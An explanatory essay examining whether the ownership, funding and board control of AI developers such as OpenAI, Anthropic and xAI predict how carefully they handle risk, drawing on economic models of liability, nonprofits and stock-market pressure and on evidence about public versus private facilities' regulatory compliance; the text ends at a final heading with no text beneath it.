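# Does ownership and funding structure predict how carefully an AI developer handles risk?

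## What do ownership, funding and control mean for an AI developer?

AI developers, the organisations that train and release AI models, take many legal forms. Google DeepMind belongs to a listed company, Alphabet. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, but trustees with no financial stake in the company can elect most of its directors. Governments fund some smaller laboratories, and philanthropists fund others. People who regulate, fund or work for these organisations have reason to ask whether an outsider can predict how carefully a developer will handle risk from who owns it, who pays for it and who can overrule its managers.

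Some developers evidently think that ownership and funding structure predicts how carefully a developer handles risk. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted more than this because the form allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answer to the public or give them a motive to serve it. OpenAI claims "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry".

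Others doubt that any of this changes much. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that all three put money first when it conflicts with their mission. She attributes this to the cost of training and running AI systems, which forces every developer to keep raising funds regardless of its charter. In public administration research, Andrews, Boyne and Walker (2011) argued in *Dimensions of publicness and organizational performance* that management and organisation matter more for performance than whether an organisation is public or private.

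Much of the disagreement is about whether people with the power to say no will use it when refusing is expensive, and whether their refusal will last. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned four days later. One can read this as evidence that the board's power was real or that it was only nominal.

### Degrees of publicness

Barry Bozeman, a scholar of public administration, argued in *All Organizations Are Public* (1987) that the usual division of organisations into public and private is too crude. On his account, political and economic authority both shape every organisation to some degree. Political authority affects even a private firm that must obey regulators or sell to ministries. Economic authority is the power that comes with owning property and trading in markets. An organisation may be strongly shaped by both, like an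 arms manufacturer, or only slightly by either, like a village chess club.

Publicness is the degree to which an organisation is owned, funded or controlled by political authority rather than by markets. Ownership is the claim on an organisation's profits and on whatever is left if it closes. Funding concerns whether the money comes from customers, investors, taxpayers or donors. Control is the power to choose the people in charge and to overrule them. Andrews and colleagues used these three dimensions. Accountability is a useful addition, covering whom managers must explain themselves to and what that party can do if the explanation is poor. For example, a regulator may be able to fine a company even if it has no say in choosing the directors.

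An ordinary defence contractor can be privately owned but largely publicly funded. Private shareholders own Huntington Ingalls Industries, a listed American shipbuilder, and elect its board. But the company builds aircraft carriers for the US Navy, and nearly all its revenue comes from the US government, whose staff supervise the work in the yard. Its accountability therefore falls somewhere between that of a private company and that of a public one.

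Political authority is fairly weak at most of the leading AI developers, so publicness alone would not distinguish them. A better guide is whether a developer is subject to a third kind of authority, held by a charity or trust with a duty to a mission rather than by the state or the market. A developer is mission-controlled if such a body can appoint a majority of its board. OpenAI and Anthropic both meet this definition.

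Ownership and control are even more separate at Anthropic than at the shipyard, so knowing who owns Anthropic reveals little about who runs it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the directors but has no claim on profits. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and also has no claim on profits. The strategic business partners mostly hold shares with a full claim on profits and almost no vote.

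xAI, which makes the Grok models, is the reverse case. It is now part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which went public in June 2026. Musk's economic stake is large but well short of everything: Fortune (2026) reported a letter from investment-fund overseers who put it at 42% of the equity, against 79% of the control. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) gave his voting power before the listing as 85.1%. Either figure is enough. As SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus, sets out, Musk can elect the entire board for as long as he keeps his majority of the votes. Only a class of shares that he controls can remove him as chief executive or chairman.

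Anthropic and SpaceX both count as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq stock exchange rules, which lets them skip some of the exchange's governance requirements. They share this status even though a founder can choose every director at SpaceX, while the founders' votes fill only a minority of the board seats at Anthropic. Other broad labels also leave out a lot. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, listed the legal forms of eight developers in its winter 2025 index and described Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud identically, as for-profit companies.

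Funding can also give leverage to a party with no vote. Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its listing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is more than four times the $33.2 billion of revenue that Lévesque cites for the first nine months of 2026. One of Anthropic's important suppliers is SpaceX, the parent company of a competitor. Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for computing power, under a contract that Axios found in SpaceX's filing. A chart of shareholders would not show this dependence, though the contract's size does not show that SpaceX has used it to apply pressure.

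### The main developers in late 2026

The power to stop a release is worth recording separately from the power to appoint the board, because different people may hold them. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that at OpenAI, the chief executive or his designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* quotes a commitment, obtained by Delaware's attorney general, that the committee may halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

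Anthropic's rules are in its safety framework, the published document in which a developer sets out how it tests for dangerous capabilities and when it will add safeguards or stop. Under the version adopted in July 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on deployment. The board and the trust must also approve the risk report if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. The board's role in other cases is less certain. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions.

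| Developer | Owner | Main funding | Who appoints the board | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation 26%, Microsoft about 27%, staff and other investors 47%* | Investors and sales | OpenAI Foundation | Chief executive or designee; the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | Public shareholders, founders, staff, and business partners including Amazon and Google | Investors and sales | Long-Term Benefit Trust (four of seven seats); general shareholder vote, in which the founders hold 50.1% (three seats) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and the trust |
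| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, a listed company | Alphabet's revenue, mostly from advertising* | Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board; its two founders hold most of the votes* | Management of Google and Alphabet* |
| Meta | Public shareholders and Mark Zuckerberg | Advertising revenue* | Shareholders; Zuckerberg holds most of the votes* | Meta's management, under Zuckerberg* |
| xAI | SpaceX, a listed company | SpaceX's sales and investors | Elon Musk, through his majority of SpaceX votes | SpaceX's management, under Musk |
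| DeepSeek (private, China) | Liang Wenfeng, its founder, as controlling owner* | High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang co-founded* | Liang, as controlling owner* | DeepSeek's management, under Liang* |
| Technology Innovation Institute (state-funded, Abu Dhabi) | Government of Abu Dhabi* | Government of Abu Dhabi* | Government of Abu Dhabi* | The institute's management and the government council above it* |
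| Allen Institute for AI (charity-funded, United States) | None: a nonprofit has no shareholders | The estate of Paul Allen, co-founder of Microsoft* | — | The institute's management* |

*An asterisk marks the position as of 2025. A dash marks a point not established.*

Where the last column names only management, ordinary company law applies, so managers decide what to release and whoever appoints the board can have them replaced. Courts and regulators can intervene at any of the eight developers.

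The percentages for OpenAI come from its *Our structure* and are as of October 2025, when its reorganisation closed, so later share sales may have diluted these stakes. The Foundation controls the business through special rights to appoint and replace every director, whatever the size of its stake. The row for xAI may soon be out of date. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, described merger talks in late November between SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's car company, and estimated that Musk might hold about 74% of the votes in the combined company.

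### What "careful" can mean

"Careful" is as ambiguous as "ownership", since people use it to refer to the harm an organisation causes, the precautions it takes or its openness about both.

Most people ultimately care about harm, which researchers can count in older industries, for example as injuries in a mine or deaths in a nursing home. Precautions are steps an organisation takes in the hope of preventing harm, such as hiring more nurses or testing a model before release. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development. The pause was a precaution, whether or not it prevents any harm. Openness is different from both harm and precaution. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 commits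 it to publish a risk report every three to six months and to disclose where it has redacted something, but a developer could do all of that while running serious risks.

These are easy to confuse. Suppose two reactor operators have the same number of faults, but one reports all of them and the other reports half. Anyone who counts reported faults will conclude that the operator that reports everything is twice as dangerous. Counting precautions can also mislead, because a safety committee appears on the organisation chart even if it never meets.

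The AI harms that worry people most are tail risks, meaning they are unlikely but very severe, so a clean record is weak evidence that a developer is careful. A developer whose conduct carries a 1% chance of disaster each year has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one (0.99 multiplied by itself ten times). A developer that halves the yearly risk has about a 95% chance. After a decade, both will most likely have clean records, even though one has been twice as dangerous. Comparisons of AI developers therefore rely heavily on their precautions and openness, but the evidence on these is also thin. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because the law requires these companies to publish so little.

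Mission drift is a gradual shift of an organisation's conduct away from its stated purpose. Avoiding it is different from handling risk carefully. A laboratory whose stated purpose was to publish everything, for example, could release something dangerous while staying faithful to that purpose.

### Why risk aversion is not safety

Studies of ownership often measure risk aversion, the reluctance of managers to take chances. Risk aversion can lead to careful conduct, but that depends on whose losses the manager fears. A risk-averse hospital director who fears scandal might refuse to try a new surgical technique that would save lives, because no one would blame the director for deaths under the old one.

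A company can take a large risk with its investors' money while keeping the risk to its neighbours small. For example, it can spend all its money on an unproven rocket and still clear the beach before each launch.

In AI, reducing the risk to the company can increase the risk to outsiders, because falling behind is itself a danger to the company. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the business will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the making of better AI systems. A manager who believed that, and whose greatest fear was that the company would fail, would pursue it. That is the cautious choice for the company, but it may not be for everyone else. So a finding that one type of owner makes managers more cautious about debt or investment does not by itself show that outsiders are any safer.

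### How researchers isolate the effect of ownership

Simply comparing public and private organisations does not work well, because they differ in so much else. A state may own the oldest mines, or a charity may run hospitals in the poorest districts. Most of the strong studies get around this with a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers find organisations that changed owners, measure how their record changed, and subtract the change over the same period in similar organisations that kept their owners:

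effect = (after − before, where ownership changed) − (after − before, where it did not)

Suppose injuries in a group of mines fall from 8 to 7 per hundred workers after a sale, while injuries in similar unsold mines fall from 8 to 5 over the same years, perhaps because of better equipment. The estimated effect of the sale is (7 − 8) − (5 − 8) = +2. Although injuries fell, the sold mines seem to have had two more per hundred workers than they would have had without the sale.

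The calculation depends on the assumption that both groups would have followed parallel paths without the sale. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together in the years before it, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove that they would have continued to do so. The assumption fails if buyers choose mines that were already getting worse, or if a new law affects only one group in the year of the sale. The method also needs a fair number of organisations in both groups, or a single unusual case can decide the result.

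AI developers meet almost none of these conditions. There are few of them, they change structure one at a time, and the technology changes so fast that a developer's behaviour before and after such a change is hardly comparable. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and it paused general releases eleven days later. No otherwise identical company stayed private, so nobody can know what Anthropic would have done without the listing.

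## Why might ownership or funding change how much care is taken?

There are so few AI developers to compare that any forecast of how a stock listing or a new charter will affect one of them has to rely on theory. Economists and legal scholars have proposed several reasons why owners and funders might affect how much care an organisation takes. They developed these ideas for settings such as nuclear plants, nurseries and prisons, so the ideas need some adapting before they apply to AI.

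### Harm larger than the company

A company cannot lose more than it has, so it may take too little care when an accident could cost more than it could pay. Shavell (1986) analyzed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and may then spend too little on keeping it safe.

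Suppose an AI accident would cost $100 billion and the developer has $10 billion. Spending $0.5 billion on a precaution would cut the chance of the accident from 2% to 1%.

society's gain = (2% − 1%) × $100 billion = $1 billion

developer's saving = (2% − 1%) × $10 billion = $0.1 billion

The precaution is worth twice as much to society as it costs, but a developer that counts only its own losses will not pay for it. These numbers are invented, and the largest developers have far more than $10 billion, but multiplying every figure by ten would not change the decision.

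Now suppose that whoever controls the developer also cares about the $90 billion of losses that would fall on other people. Let w be the weight the controller puts on them, from 0 (ignoring them) to 1 (treating them like the developer's own). The controller buys the precaution if

0.01 × (10 + 90w) ≥ 0.5

so w must be at least 4/9. In other words, the controller has to care a little less than half as much about other people's losses as about the developer's.

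A developer with more to lose needs less concern for others to be willing to buy the precaution. With at least $50 billion at stake, it would do so even if w were zero. This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a developer pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care, so buying the precaution could remove its liability altogether. Shavell showed that this strengthens the incentive to take care. In the example, $25 billion at stake would then be enough, though a developer with $10 billion would still refuse.

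Ownership can change a developer's exposure to liability. Shavell noted that extending liability to a related party, such as a parent company, reduces risk if that party has assets of its own at stake and can control the one causing the harm. A laboratory inside a company as rich as Alphabet could therefore have more reason to take care than an independent one, if courts let victims collect from the parent. Compulsory insurance also helps if insurers can observe precautions and charge less for them. If they can't, an insured developer may take less care than an uninsured one. Shavell (2005) also considered requiring a minimum level of assets for anyone who takes up a dangerous activity, but this would exclude careful small developers along with careless ones.

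The decision also depends on how well informed managers are. If they wrongly believe that the precaution would cut the risk only from 2% to 1.8%, they will value it at $0.2 billion at most and refuse it even if w is 1.

So for a precaution at a given price, legal form matters only if it changes the developer's exposure, its information, or w. A company that rewrites its charter but keeps the same assets, reports from its safety staff, and controllers should behave as before.

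### Can a ban on taking profits make managers more careful?

Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar, argued in 1980 that nonprofits have an advantage where buyers cannot judge what they are getting. Parents who pay a nursery in advance, for example, may worry that it will hire cheaper and less competent staff, because a for-profit owner would keep the savings. A nonprofit may not pay its surplus to those who control it, a rule called the nondistribution constraint. Its managers therefore gain less by cheating, so parents have more reason to trust it. Scholars call this the contract-failure theory, because an ordinary contract fails to protect the buyer.

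Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) turned the idea into a simple model in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*. A founder collects payment before choosing the quality, which no court can verify. Poor quality saves money but harms the founder in other ways, such as a damaged reputation or, for a founder who cares about customers, a guilty conscience. A for-profit founder keeps the savings as income, while a nonprofit founder can take them only as perks, such as better offices or longer holidays, and values a dollar of perks at d dollars of income, where d is less than 1.

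Suppose cutting a corner saves $100, while the damage to the founder's reputation and conscience feels like losing $70. A for-profit founder comes out $30 ahead and cuts the corner. If d is 0.6, a nonprofit founder gets perks worth only $60, which is less than the $70 loss, and so doesn't cut the corner.

In the AI example, controllers who can enjoy the developer's money only as perks count both the price of the precaution and the developer's own losses at a fraction d of their value, but they do not discount their concern for other people. They buy the precaution if 0.01 × (10d + 90w) ≥ 0.5d, so w has to reach only 4/9 of d. If d is 0.6, a weight of about 0.27 is enough, but if w is zero, they still refuse. The ban on taking profits reduces how much concern for outsiders is needed, but does not create that concern.

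Glaeser and Shleifer also found that, under fairly mild assumptions, founders who care more about quality are more likely to choose nonprofit status. Nonprofits might therefore be more careful because of who starts them, in which case the advantage could disappear when the founders leave. High profits make nonprofit status less attractive, because the founder gives up more by taking them as perks instead of cash. Nonprofit status is also a credible promise only if the founder cannot later convert the organisation to a for-profit and keep the gains. An AI laboratory that begins as a charity and then develops a very profitable product will face both pressures.

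The theory of nonprofits is about protecting buyers, donors and staff. Buyers may pay a nonprofit more because they trust it, which gives a founder a selfish reason to choose that form. Bystanders who might be harmed in an AI disaster pay nothing, so the founder gets no such market reward for protecting them.

*Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, disputes even the claim about buyers. It argues that lowering quality saves effort as well as money, and that nonprofit managers can benefit from the saved effort even if they cannot take profits. It adds that untrustworthy providers can also set up as nonprofits, so buyers should not infer much from nonprofit status. How far this objection applies to AI depends on the precaution. A ban on taking profits should help more with precautions that mainly cost money, such as computing time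 for tests, than with those that mainly take managers' effort, such as reading unwelcome reports and acting on them.

Hwang and Lund raise a different objection in *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). They think an organisation's sense of purpose explains whether it has a nonprofit structure better than buyers' ignorance does. Most dental practices are for-profit even though patients can hardly judge the work, while the clothing company Patagonia has a nonprofit structure even though clothing buyers can judge quality fairly well.

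OpenAI and Anthropic apply the constraint only at the top, to the foundation and the trustees. Their staff hold shares and get richer as the business grows. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, still consider such structures more promising than a benefit corporation alone, because they change who chooses the people in charge. In the example, these structures give the decision to someone whose w may be higher.

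### Cost cuts that a contract cannot forbid

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a contractor to run it. They argue that no contract can cover everything, so whoever owns a prison or hospital decides what its contract leaves open.

In their model, a manager can put effort into cutting costs, which also harms quality, or into improving quality. A private contractor can cut costs without asking anyone, but to be paid for an improvement, the contractor must bargain with the government, and the two split the gain equally. A public employee needs the government's approval for both kinds of change and bargains from a weaker position, because the government can hire someone else to carry them out.

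| Who decides | Effort on cutting costs continues until | Effort on improving quality continues until |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal planner | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Private contractor | c′ = 1 | ½β′ = 1 |
| Public employee | (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 | (λ/2)β′ = 1 |

Here c′ is the money saved by one more unit of cost-cutting effort, b′ is the damage that unit does to quality, and β′ is the net gain from one more unit of effort on improvement. A unit of effort costs 1. The parameter λ ranges from 0, for an employee the government can easily replace, to 1, for one it cannot replace.

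Contractors cut costs too far because they don't take the damage into account (b′ is missing from their row). They also put too little effort into improvement, but usually more than public employees, who put too little into both improvement and cost-cutting. Public ownership is therefore better when cost-cutting does a lot of damage and there is little scope for improvement.

Hart and colleagues thought that prisons fit this description. Private prisons in the United States were perhaps 10% cheaper, mostly because they paid guards less. Accreditation standards typically required written policies but did not specify their contents. In Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over fifteen months, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51. The difference is suggestive, but the comparison covers only three prisons, which may have reported injuries differently.

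AI developers mostly sell to businesses and the public, not to governments. But Hart and colleagues point out that one can also think of regulation as an incomplete contract. A rule might require developers to test each model for dangerous capabilities without specifying how much effort to put into the tests. A developer could then assign two people for a week instead of twenty for a month, and still comply.

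Ownership also affects how early someone can intervene. Hart and colleagues imagined a private company holding a country's nuclear weapons under contract. A government can dismiss one of its own generals on suspicion of treason, but it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract before acting against the company, which might be too late. The OpenAI Foundation's right to replace directors similarly lets it act before anyone has broken a rule, while a regulator usually has to wait for a violation.

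### Managers who must please the stock market

Even a manager who would bear the full cost of an accident may neglect precautions whose benefits come only in the long run. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that this can happen even when investors are perfectly rational. Investors use current profits to forecast future ones, so managers who care about today's share price have a reason to raise current profits by skipping a worthwhile investment that outsiders cannot see. Investors expect this and discount reported profits. They would also discount the profits of a manager who made the investment, so making it would lower today's share price.

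Stein derived how far managers will go. Let S be the amount of next year's profit that they would sacrifice to report one more dollar this year:

S = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα/r]

If investors require a 10% return, managers who expect to sell none of their shares at the current price would give up $1.10 next year for a dollar now, which is what a long-term owner would want. Managers who expect to sell just 10% of their shares would give up $1.83 if α, which measures how strongly current profits affect investors' forecasts, is 0.5.

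Investments are most at risk of being cut when outsiders cannot tell them apart from ordinary running costs. Investors can see a new data centre, but they may not notice that a safety team has shrunk. Managers who expect to sell their shares before any accident also stand to lose less money from one.

Private developers can face this pressure too. Stein's π can also represent the risk of a takeover or the need to raise money by issuing new shares. A private AI developer that depends on its next funding round may therefore be under more pressure than a listed company with plenty of cash and a founder who holds most of the votes.

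The effect should be weaker at young companies, because investors can learn little about their future from current profits. Stein reported that analysts of technology start-ups joked that they didn't worry about current earnings until those turned positive. Investors in AI may look instead at sales growth or new models, which would give managers a reason to rush releases rather than inflate profits.

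### Forces that push the other way

The profit motive can also encourage care, because a developer with a reputation for dangerous products may lose customers. Glaeser and Shleifer list reputation among the alternatives to nonprofit status. Reputation works best as a deterrent to failures that customers notice and care about. As with liability, its effect is limited because owners can lose no more than the value of the business.

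Shutdowns are another private cost. If a regulator closes a reactor after a minor fault, the operator loses revenue every day it stays closed. Suppose the $0.5 billion precaution in the AI example also prevented smaller failures that would force the developer to take its models offline, saving $0.4 billion in expected revenue. The developer would then break even on the precaution without any concern for others. But avoiding shutdowns adds to the incentive to prevent disasters only when the same precaution also prevents ordinary breakdowns.

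Private owners may manage better. The economist Michael Jensen, Stein's main opponent, thought that pressure from the stock market disciplines managers who would otherwise run companies to suit themselves. Nonprofits don't face this pressure. In a separate essay on nonprofit governance, Glaeser found signs that elite workers had taken control of hospitals, museums, universities and churches, although these institutions still did their basic jobs reasonably well, probably because they had to compete. McDonnell and Rozenshtein raise a similar concern about AI developers whose boards choose their own successors, because outsiders can't easily correct a board that is incompetent or has misunderstood its mission. They add that a nonprofit might be too cautious and so delay large benefits.

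Public owners usually have several aims. In their basic model, Hart and colleagues assume that the government serves the public, but they also consider politicians who use public bodies to reward supporters with jobs, or who take bribes to privatise them. A minister might want a state AI laboratory to be safe, employ local graduates and overtake a foreign rival, all on the same budget. The government may also be reluctant to punish its own laboratory for an accident. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that governments could become the most dangerous developers if they enter a military race.

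Competition can lead even a well-intentioned controller to skip a precaution that would benefit society. If taking the precaution in the example meant losing another $0.6 billion of business to a faster rival, its total cost to the developer would be $1.1 billion. Any controller would gain at most $1 billion from it, even with w at 1. Society would still be better off if the developer took the precaution, because the rival would gain most of the business the developer lost. The exception would be if the rival was so careless that moving customers to it increased the overall danger. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue more broadly that one developer's caution does little good if its competitors race ahead.

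### What the theories predict for three kinds of developer

| Theory | State-owned | Nonprofit-controlled | Listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansmann | Outside the theory, though officials also cannot pocket profits | More trustworthy where customers cannot judge quality | More tempted to cheat customers on hidden quality |
| Glaeser and Shleifer | Weak incentives to cut hidden quality | More careful if controllers already care about harm and cannot convert and cash out | Takes more of the savings from hidden cuts |
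| Hart and colleagues | Fewer harmful cost cuts, but fewer improvements | Not covered; depends on whether managers gain from the savings | More harmful cost cuts, but more improvements |
| Shavell | More careful if the treasury must pay for harm | Same as a listed developer with equal assets | Careful only up to the value of its assets |
| Stein | Little pressure from share prices | Little pressure, unless it needs investors' money | Cuts long-term spending that investors cannot see |

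Some of these predictions conflict. Hansmann's theory predicts more care from a nonprofit than from a listed company, while Shavell's predicts more care from whichever has more to lose. In the worked example, a listed developer with $50 billion at stake would buy the precaution out of self-interest alone, while a nonprofit-controlled developer with $10 billion at stake would buy it only if its controllers cared enough about other people. This matters for AI because a charity that refuses outside investment may stay well-intentioned but too poor to pay for the harm it could cause.

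In Hart and colleagues' model, state ownership of AI developers is better if safety depends mostly on not skipping known precautions, while private ownership tends to be better if safety depends more on inventing better ones. AI safety seems to need both, which makes it more like health care than prisons. Hart and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about health care, where cost-cutting can do great damage but innovation is also very valuable.

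Stein and Jensen disagree about whether pressure on a listed developer does harm or good, and the developer's accounts may not show who is right. Cutting waste raises current profits, but so does cutting useful investment that outsiders cannot see, and Stein warned that observers could easily mistake one for the other. If a developer's costs fall after it lists, investors may not know whether it has dropped a pointless project or stopped looking for dangerous faults.

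## Are government-owned organisations more careful?

There are reasons to expect a state-owned AI developer to be more careful, but the evidence from other public organisations is mixed. An official who tries something new and fails may face an inquiry, while one who succeeds rarely gets rich from it. In Hart and colleagues' model, public employees also have less incentive to make harmful cost cuts. However, surveys only partly support the common assumption that public managers avoid risk, and publicly owned facilities in the United States have broken environmental rules somewhat more often than private ones.

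### Are public managers more risk-averse?

Bozeman and Kingsley (1998), in *Risk Culture in Public and Private Organizations*, asked managers in questionnaires whether they thought their co-workers and superiors took risks and encouraged others to do so. The answers varied a great deal between organisations, but whether an organisation was public or private explained little of the variation. Managers reported more risk-taking where top leaders trusted their staff and the organisation had a clear mission. They reported less where there was a lot of red tape, where promotion had little to do with performance, or where elected officials were closely involved.

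A later survey of American managers did find that those in government saw more risk aversion around them than those in nonprofits, mainly because top managers trusted their staff less and formal rules made it harder to reward good performers and remove poor ones. It measured risk aversion with only two questions, which Bozeman and Kingsley had also used. Both surveys recorded managers' impressions of their organisations, not what the organisations did, and neither was about harm to outsiders. There is little other evidence. In *Risk, Reform and Organizational Culture*, Bozeman (2004) counted only a handful of studies with systematic evidence on risk-taking by public agencies.

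Research on how well public bodies perform is more plentiful but not much clearer. Andrews and colleagues concluded from a review of such studies that management matters more than publicness. They found that publicness did affect efficiency and equity, but that the size and even the direction of the effect varied with the design of the study. *Publicness, Organisational Characteristics and Performance* (Anderson, 2013) notes that few of these studies measured more than one of ownership, funding and control. A study that recorded only ownership would classify a shipbuilder that depends on navy contracts as an ordinary private company.

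Anderson's exploratory study of 164 English hospital pharmacies found that the number of management layers between a pharmacy and the top of its organisation was associated with the quality of the pharmacy's work. Something similar might be true of an AI developer's safety team, and knowing who owns the developer would not show how many layers are above that team.

*The End of Publicness?*, a review of research on health care, concludes that public and private organisations are alike in all important respects and that researchers should stop studying publicness. That seems premature. If most studies measured only one dimension of publicness, their conflicting results are weak evidence that ownership makes no difference.

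### Public utilities and environmental rules

Better evidence on conduct comes from comparing facilities that do the same job under different owners. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) found that government-owned facilities in the United States violated the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act more often than private ones, and that regulators were less likely to penalise them for it.

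Konisky and Teodoro's data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities. They chose these industries because public and private facilities in them are similar. For example, a public hospital has much the same pollution to control as a private one. They adjusted for factors including each facility's size, past record and state, and the income and ethnic makeup of the surrounding county.

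| Outcome | Average for all facilities | Publicly owned compared with private |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking any Clean Air Act rule | 11% of facilities a year | 9% more likely |
| High-priority Clean Air Act violation | 5% of facilities a year | 20% more likely |
| Drinking water: health violations | 0.15 per utility a year | 14% more |
| Drinking water: monitoring violations | 0.69 per utility a year | 29% more |
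| Any sanction for a Clean Air Act violator | — | 1% less likely (could be chance) |
| Fine for a Clean Air Act violator | — | 20% less likely |
| Formal action against a drinking water violator | — | 3% less likely (could be chance) |

These differences are modest. For power plants and hospitals, they amount to about one percentage point in a given year. A public water utility would commit one more health violation than a similar private one roughly every fifty years, and one more monitoring violation every five or six years. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the Clean Air Act sample to include other kinds of large polluters, public facilities still did worse, but chance could have explained the gap.

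Konisky and Teodoro also compared different facilities with each other, whereas research on the sale of US reactors has followed the same facilities through a change of owner. Public bodies sometimes have to serve places that private companies avoid, and adjusting for local poverty may not fully account for that. In the only earlier statistical comparison that Konisky and Teodoro could find, Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference to water utilities' compliance. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the detailed results of that study are broadly consistent with their own.

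The gap in monitoring violations is evidence about openness, because a utility commits these violations when it fails to take enough water samples, analyse them properly, report a breach quickly or tell the public about the quality of its water. Health violations can result from a polluted source outside managers' control, but Konisky and Teodoro attribute monitoring violations largely to management. So public ownership did not make these utilities more open, even though their customers could vote.

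The monitoring gap also makes the health figures less certain, because a utility that skips tests may miss contamination it would otherwise have had to report. The true gap in health violations could therefore be larger than 14%. State governments also fail to pass on some violations to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal regulator. Konisky and Teodoro suspect that any bias this causes favours public utilities.

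### Why regulators go easier on public bodies

Konisky and Teodoro think that public bodies find it harder to obey rules and face milder consequences for breaking them. A private utility that needs a new filter can usually recover the cost from its customers through a routine process, but a public one has to win the support of elected officials, whose voters dislike higher bills.

If the public utility breaks the rule instead, it has no shareholders to alarm and few competitors that could take its customers. The regulator may also find it politically difficult to punish another public body. A fine would fall on the same public the regulator is supposed to protect, and nobody can close a town's only water supplier. Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, remark that the EPA could hardly put the US Navy out of business. Officials may also sympathise with one another, and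 public bodies often have powerful allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity producer, lost a series of court decisions over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, then obtained an exemption through legislation.

The enforcement figures support this account only in part. Regulators were clearly less likely to fine public power plants and hospitals than private ones, but the other two gaps were small. If regulators treated public and private water utilities identically, a gap in formal action at least this large would still appear about 18% of the time. Konisky and Teodoro still take that gap seriously because they had records for almost every utility of that size. They did not observe the regulators' reasoning, and they suggest that case studies could test whether politics explains the differences in enforcement.

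In *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Indiana University's press release about the study, Konisky warned against reading the findings as a case for privatisation. He said privatisation can bring other problems, such as a loss of accountability and overspending on infrastructure, and that public bodies might comply more if they had stronger incentives and more help.

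### How cautious managers can break more rules

Public managers could be more cautious than private ones and still run facilities that break more rules, because asking for the money to comply is itself risky for them. Konisky and Teodoro assume that a facility obeys a rule if doing so costs less than it would expect to lose by breaking it. A simplified version is

C + P < q × (F + R)

where C is the price of the equipment, P is the cost of the struggle to get the money, q is the chance of a penalty, F is the fine, and R is the loss of business and reputation that comes with it.

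Suppose C and F are both $1 million. For a private utility, P is $0.1 million, q is 50% and R is $2 million. Obeying the rule costs $1.1 million and breaking it costs $1.5 million on average, so the utility obeys. A public utility with a q of 40% but otherwise the same numbers would also obey, because breaking the rule would still cost $1.2 million on average. But if q stayed at 40% and P rose to $0.5 million because the utility had to fight for higher water bills, obeying would cost $1.5 million and the utility would break the rule. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the difficulty of raising money could matter more than a lenient regulator.

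A manager who fears blame makes this worse. Asking the city council to raise bills before an election is sure to cause a row, but the old filter may not fail until someone else is in charge, so the manager may not replace it. Colleagues answering a survey might describe this as avoiding risk, even though the regulator would record a violation.

This could explain a pattern that *Business Risk Management in Government* describes, drawing on British experience. Official inquiries often find that public bodies took risks without careful planning, yet critics complain almost as often that public servants are too risk-averse. The explanation is still a hypothesis, because the surveys did not record violations and Konisky and Teodoro did not survey managers. If it is right, the director of a state-owned AI laboratory might skip an expensive test to avoid asking a minister for a delay.

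### Political protection without state ownership

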